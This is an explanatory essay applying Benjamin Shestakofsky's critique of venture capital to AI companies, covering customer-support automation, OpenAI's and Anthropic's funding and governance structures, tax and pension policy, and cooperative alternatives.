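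The main estimates also pool all occupations, so they do not show what is happening to support agents. The study cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on productivity in call centers, but higher productivity could mean fewer agents or more support for each customer. Shestakofsky's brief for the Scholars Strategy Network gives a hopeful precedent from the economist James Bessen. Power looms cut the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth by an estimated 98 percent, yet the number of weaving jobs rose because people bought so much more cloth. Customers might likewise want far more support if it were cheap, and few AllDone users ever found the company's voicemail number. But the precedent may not apply, because an AI system can handle many support conversations by itself, while a power loom still needed a weaver.

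Royer's *Research summary*, an account of Shestakofsky's study, described persuasion, support and empathy as still difficult to automate, which was reasonable in 2020. AI now looks able to do the teaching that Carol did, because it can patiently explain a website at any hour. Calming a seller whose fees have just risen may be harder to automate. Shestakofsky told Au that an automated system would not help such people, who need to feel that someone has heard and understood them. That is a claim about what users will accept, and AllDone's users never had a capable AI system to compare with Carol. A direct test would give similar upset customers either a person or an AI system with the same power to grant refunds, then compare how many in each group stayed.

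AI has created work for people who write examples for models and judge their answers, and some of this work is now done in the United States. In Omnia's *‘Never Again’* (2024), Shestakofsky said that traditional outsourcing companies were increasingly organizing such work, which was creating "more deeply embedded employment relationships". AllDone's Philippine workers sometimes did something similar when they helped teach software to take over their own tasks. AI training jobs fit his prediction that new work appears around new machines, but each job lasts only as long as the models can still learn from the person doing it.

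## What the argument implies for AI companies and for policy

Shestakofsky addressed the AI boom most directly in 2024, when he told University of California Press that generative AI startups had become the center of attention in Silicon Valley and that venture capital was once again "setting the agenda, unleashing experimental technologies that expose us all to substantial risk". He did not specify the risks. In the book, he argues that people who study AI systems without looking at capital neglect "an important influence on our technological future".

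His later work on AI stays at this general level. In *Relationships That Matter*, Narayan and Shestakofsky (2024) advise researchers to look at the relationships between finance and technology, monopoly and competition, the makers and adopters of AI, and high-status and low-status workers. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), which he wrote with Zhang, Milton and colleagues, is about the people who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave. His co-authors included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft. He has since moved to Cornell University, where he studies work and political economy "in the age of AI", according to his Scholars Strategy Network profile.

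Shestakofsky does not appear to have published a developed view on frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models) or on the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists no title on either subject. He also uses the word "AI" loosely, and he called its definition "ambiguous, contested, and ever-changing" in Omnia's *The Social Structures That Shape AI*.

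Other critics have connected venture capital to AI more directly. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, said that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype", a remark that Jacobin's *Don’t Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) applies to AI. O’Reilly's *AI Has an Uber Problem* criticizes "blitzscaling", in which a startup spends investors' money to win customers as fast as it can, often by charging less than the service costs to provide.

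### How well the mechanism fits AI companies

Shestakofsky has not studied OpenAI or Anthropic, so applying his account to them is an inference, but the way they are funded looks similar. Venture funding for AI startups reached a record $202.3 billion worldwide in 2025, nearly half of all startup investment, according to Keppler's *AI Startups Are Booming, but a Bust May Be Looming*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, puts OpenAI's valuation at $29 billion in 2023 and $80 billion in February 2024. It had reached $500 billion by September 2025, according to Fortune's *GV’s David Krane and Greycroft’s Dana Settle break down where the AI boom really stands* (2025). Investors who pay such prices are paying for future growth, as AllDone's investors did.

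Anthropic's early funding rounds were far larger than AllDone's. Weiss (2026) notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that Anthropic raised $124 million in its Series A, when the median was $11 million, and $580 million in its Series B, when the median was $23 million. He also cites a February 2026 news report in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke of "incredible commercial pressure" that was hard to balance against safety. AllDone's managers told Shestakofsky something similar, but commercial pressure can come from customers and rivals as well as investors.

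The investors fit the argument less well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's Series A, and Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX led its Series B. Weiss describes both as known for their concern about catastrophic AI risk. Much of the later money came from companies that sell computing. AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* lists Microsoft as OpenAI's backer and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's.

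A cloud company can profit from a lab without selling its shares in the lab. Suppose it invests $1 billion, all of which the lab spends on the cloud company's servers. If running those servers costs $600 million, the cloud company has paid $600 million for shares priced at $1 billion. It may also get early access to the lab's models. Weiss argues that such investors often care more about these strategic benefits than about financial returns. *Amoral Drift* reports that a substantial part of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI was probably cloud credits.

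Shestakofsky advises asking how each kind of owner makes money. A cloud company that owns part of an AI lab has reason to want the lab to use more computing every year and to make products the company can resell. It might push for rapid development as hard as any venture fund, but a policy aimed at venture funds would not cover it.

The leading labs also have large revenues, while AllDone was still trying to show that its revenue could cover its costs. Shestakofsky and Petre expect revenue to matter more as a startup matures, though profit still comes second to valuation. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing by November 2026. After a listing, investors can sell on any trading day and no longer need a new funding round to set the price. Managers would then face pressure more like that at other listed corporations, which Shestakofsky distinguishes from venture capitalism.

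### Whether ownership rules can hold investors off

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures to keep investors from deciding how they develop AI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in promised donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that they needed billions more for computing and staff, so they created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit board's control. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment.

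A cap that high would hardly affect a venture fund, since the hypothetical fund described earlier needed only a thirtyfold winner. A lower cap could change which plan investors prefer. If the same fund could earn at most 15 times its $10 million, the risky plan's one-in-ten payout would shrink from $400 million to $150 million. The plan's average value would fall to $15 million, and the cautious plan, with its certain $20 million, would become the better choice.

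Weiss doubts that such caution would make AI safer. An investor with little to gain from future growth may object to safety work that costs money now and brings benefits years later. A cap on its shares also would not limit what a partner such as Microsoft can earn from commercial deals.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him soon left the board. *Amoral Drift* attributes the reversal to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who own a stake in future profits and can also cripple the company by leaving. Employees stood to lose a lot of money because outside investors who had planned to buy their shares were pulling out. The chapter describes its account as partly speculative.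 Employees may also have trusted Altman or thought that the board had behaved badly.

The episode complicates Shestakofsky's complaint that AllDone's contractors held no equity. Spreading ownership can make the rewards fairer without making a company more careful. Shares would also have given the contractors a reason to support whatever raised AllDone's valuation, including changes that hurt users.

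Investors' influence is easier to see in OpenAI's next reorganization. Weiss quotes a Reuters report that a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 depended on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. That December, OpenAI proposed giving the nonprofit a block of shares in place of its control. AI researchers, legal scholars and three Nobel laureates urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Elon Musk, an early funder, was already suing OpenAI.

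In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave its nonprofit in control, and in October it completed a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the board of the for-profit company, and all shareholders hold ordinary stock, apparently without caps. OpenAI said the foundation then owned about 26 percent, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The terms of investment shaped the company, as Shestakofsky would expect, and investors seem to have got the unlimited returns they wanted. But public opposition and the prospect of legal action helped preserve the nonprofit's formal control.

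Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. It also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, run by trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds special shares that eventually let it elect three of five directors. *Amoral Drift* calculated that the trust would gain this majority by 2025, because investment in Anthropic had passed the $6 billion that triggers it.

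The trust's independence has limits. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's legal advisers say the company and certain long-term shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms, but *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something unsafe and profitable. The trustees also serve one-year terms, which gives them little time to learn the business.

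Weiss concludes that such structures are fragile. Outside directors may know less than the founders about a product's dangers, and a company that needs money or servers may have to please whoever supplies them. He also thinks that unusual structures deter investors, so only a few elite startups can adopt them. He sees little need for special legal forms, because directors of ordinary corporations can already put safety first if they can plausibly argue that doing so benefits shareholders in the long run.

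*Amoral Drift* considers ways to change the incentives themselves. A lab could give staff more shares if it met safety targets over three years, though a danger might take longer than that to appear. It could also sell bonds that it would not have to repay if it kept to its social goals, or low-interest debt that would convert into shares if it abandoned them. Either way, abandoning the goals would cost the lab's existing owners money. But few investors may want to buy such bonds, and a lab needs to raise billions.

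### Taxes and pension rules

Several of Shestakofsky's proposals would make venture investing less lucrative. The simplest is to end the special tax treatment of carried interest, the share of a fund's profits that its partners receive as pay. Partners currently pay tax on that share at the long-term capital gains rate if the fund has held the investment for more than three years.

Under the present rule, the top federal rate on carried interest in 2026 is 20 percent, compared with 37 percent on ordinary income. Before state taxes and smaller federal charges, a partner owes $2 million on $10 million of carried interest and would owe $3.7 million if Congress taxed it as ordinary income. Congress kept the rule when it rewrote much of the tax code in July 2025.

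Ending the rule would move money from venture partners to the public, but it would probably do little for the people who work at startups or use their products. A partner who kept 63 cents of each extra dollar instead of 80 would still prefer the investment with the largest expected gain.

Shestakofsky also wants to end the exclusion for qualified small business stock, which lets founders, early employees and investors avoid tax on gains from shares in young companies. Congress instead expanded the exclusion in 2025. For shares issued after July 4 of that year, it raised the basic limit on tax-free gains from $10 million to $15 million per company, and the limit on a qualifying company's assets from $50 million to $75 million. Owners still must hold their shares for five years to get the full benefit, but they can now exclude half of their gain after three years and three-quarters after four.

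A founder with a $15 million gain after five years therefore owes no federal tax on it. At a 20 percent rate, the founder would have owed $1 million under the old limit and would owe $3 million if the exclusion were abolished. The exclusion matters more to a company like AllDone than to a frontier lab. Anthropic's $124 million Series A alone would have put it over the asset limit, so investors in that round or any later one are very unlikely to have qualified.

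Shestakofsky's largest proposal is to reconsider the policy changes that helped create the modern venture industry. In 1978 Congress cut the top tax rate on capital gains to 28 percent. The next year the Labor Department clarified that pension managers could hold risky investments as part of a balanced portfolio. He told Au that venture capital began to boom only after these changes, in the 1980s.

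The pension rule would probably have more effect than a higher capital gains tax. Pension funds are one of the industry's main sources of money and generally pay no tax on capital gains, so a higher rate would affect founders, venture partners and wealthy individuals but not pension funds. Barring pension managers from investing in venture funds would directly reduce the money venture funds have to invest. It might also eliminate jobs, since Bai found that startup employment rises and falls with the local supply of venture money. AI labs could still turn to cloud companies for funding.

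In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Labor Department to make it easier for workplace retirement plans to hold private investments. Dash (2026) says in *Cancer Capital*, an essay hostile to the largest venture firms, that these firms increasingly draw on pension and retail retirement money. If so, the savings of more workers now depend on the growth Shestakofsky criticizes.

### Public money, union funds and labor rules

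Other proposals would attach conditions to money that startups already receive. The Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department give entrepreneurs grants or loans, and Shestakofsky would require recipients to cap their prices or share their profits. Cities that support startup incubators could take shares in the companies they help. A city that owned 1 percent of a startup when it sold for $100 million would receive $1 million, whereas a plain grant would return nothing to the city directly.

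The federal government took a much larger stake in August 2025, when it agreed to convert grants and other support for the chipmaker Intel into about a tenth of the company. That gives taxpayers a share of any gain. Shestakofsky also wants public investment to give citizens a voice in technology, but the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

Quebec's labor unions run venture funds that support workers' pensions and invest only in startups that pass a "social assessment" of their working conditions, employment relations, and health and safety. Such an assessment would have forced AllDone to explain why nine-tenths of its workforce had no benefits. The funds must still earn returns for pensioners, so they also have an incentive to seek growth.

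Labor law could help AllDone's workers without changing how the company is funded. Shestakofsky suggests stricter action against companies that wrongly treat employees as contractors, or more benefits for contractors. Tanya, the Las Vegas agent who lost her job, could have claimed unemployment benefits if she had been classified as an employee. In May 2025, however, the Labor Department said it would stop applying a 2024 rule that had made it harder to classify workers as contractors.

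American employment law would have done little for the team in the Philippines. For workers like them, Shestakofsky proposes that technology companies monitor and disclose their global labor supply chains, including the people behind AI systems. AllDone could have afforded to pay its team more. It paid about 200 people roughly $3,200 a year each, or about $640,000 in total, so doubling their wages for a year would have used about 5 percent of its $12.5 million Series B. Today, managers might respond to the same raise by giving more of the work to AI.

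### Companies without venture capital

Shestakofsky wants these policies to make room for other kinds of ownership. His example of a private company is craigslist, the online bulletin board, which has largely refused outside investment. It charges for some listings, such as job postings in certain cities, and leaves most of the site free. Its owners have rarely changed the site since 1995, and they don't run advertisements or sell users' data. Shestakofsky concedes that craigslist became established before today's tech giants could copy or buy their competitors, and that waiting for more founders like its own could take "a very long time".

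Amara, a nonprofit, pays people around the world to caption and translate videos. Experienced workers in the United States can earn $15 an hour, more than many commercial platforms pay. Amara also lets workers talk to one another and collaborate, unlike Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small online tasks.

Up & Go's business is closest to AllDone's. New Yorkers use it to book house cleaners, who own the service as a cooperative. The cleaners receive 95 percent of the revenue, and the rest supports the app. They earn an average of $22.25 an hour, about $5 above the local average, or $10,000 more over 2,000 hours of work. A local nonprofit helped an existing cleaning cooperative build the service, so it had workers and outside support from the start. Shestakofsky acknowledges that many cooperatives struggle to find their first funding and to win customers from powerful rivals.

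A venture-backed founder could also "exit to community" by turning the company into a cooperative, trust or nonprofit instead of selling it or listing its shares. That might suit a company that has stopped growing. But investors who still hope for a thirtyfold return would have to accept much less, or somebody would have to buy them out.

Shestakofsky does not claim that these examples could together replace venture capital. "None of these models on their own is going to slay Goliath," he told Penn Today, but he thinks supporting more of them would leave room for innovation that benefits more people.

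### The case for venture capital and the cost of computing

Venture capital funds projects that a bank would be foolish to finance. Suppose a bank lent $10 million to each of the ten startups in the earlier example and nine repaid nothing. To get its $100 million back, the bank would have to charge the survivor 900 percent interest. A shareholder can recover the losses because the value of a share in the survivor has no upper limit. Weiss adds that founders usually know far more than investors about whether a technology works. Board seats and vetoes let investors learn more and block bad decisions, so they are more willing to fund something unproven.

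Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a history of venture capital, sees venture capitalists as a force for good, according to strategy+business' *Are venture capitalists misunderstood?* (2022). In Computer History Museum's *A Courage Machine* (2022), he calls venture capital "a machine for manufacturing courage". The Nation's *Abolish Venture Capitalism* cites the columnist Farhad Manjoo, who credits venture capital with the remote-work tools that kept much of the economy going during the pandemic, but counters that much of the value lies in surveillance monopolies and weapons.

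In his Zócalo Public Square essay *Are Venture Capitalists Silicon Valley’s Biggest Villains?*, Shestakofsky argues that venture capitalists get credit for funding innovation when they really fund exponential growth. He and Mallaby are partly talking about different projects. Mallaby's case is strongest for inventions that will probably fail but could become enormous. It is much weaker for a service like Up & Go, which can help its workers and customers without becoming large.

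Frontier AI is the hardest case for Shestakofsky's alternatives because training a leading model costs so much before it earns anything. If Up & Go set aside 5 percent of its revenue, it would need to sell $20 billion of house cleaning to raise $1 billion for computing. OpenAI tried operating as a nonprofit, with some of the richest donors in Silicon Valley, but gave that up within four years because donations could not cover the cost. A government could pay for computing on that scale, but the grants and city incubators that Shestakofsky discusses are far too small. A cooperative could more easily build its service on a model rented from one of the labs. Its workers would own the service, but they would depend on the lab's prices and rules.
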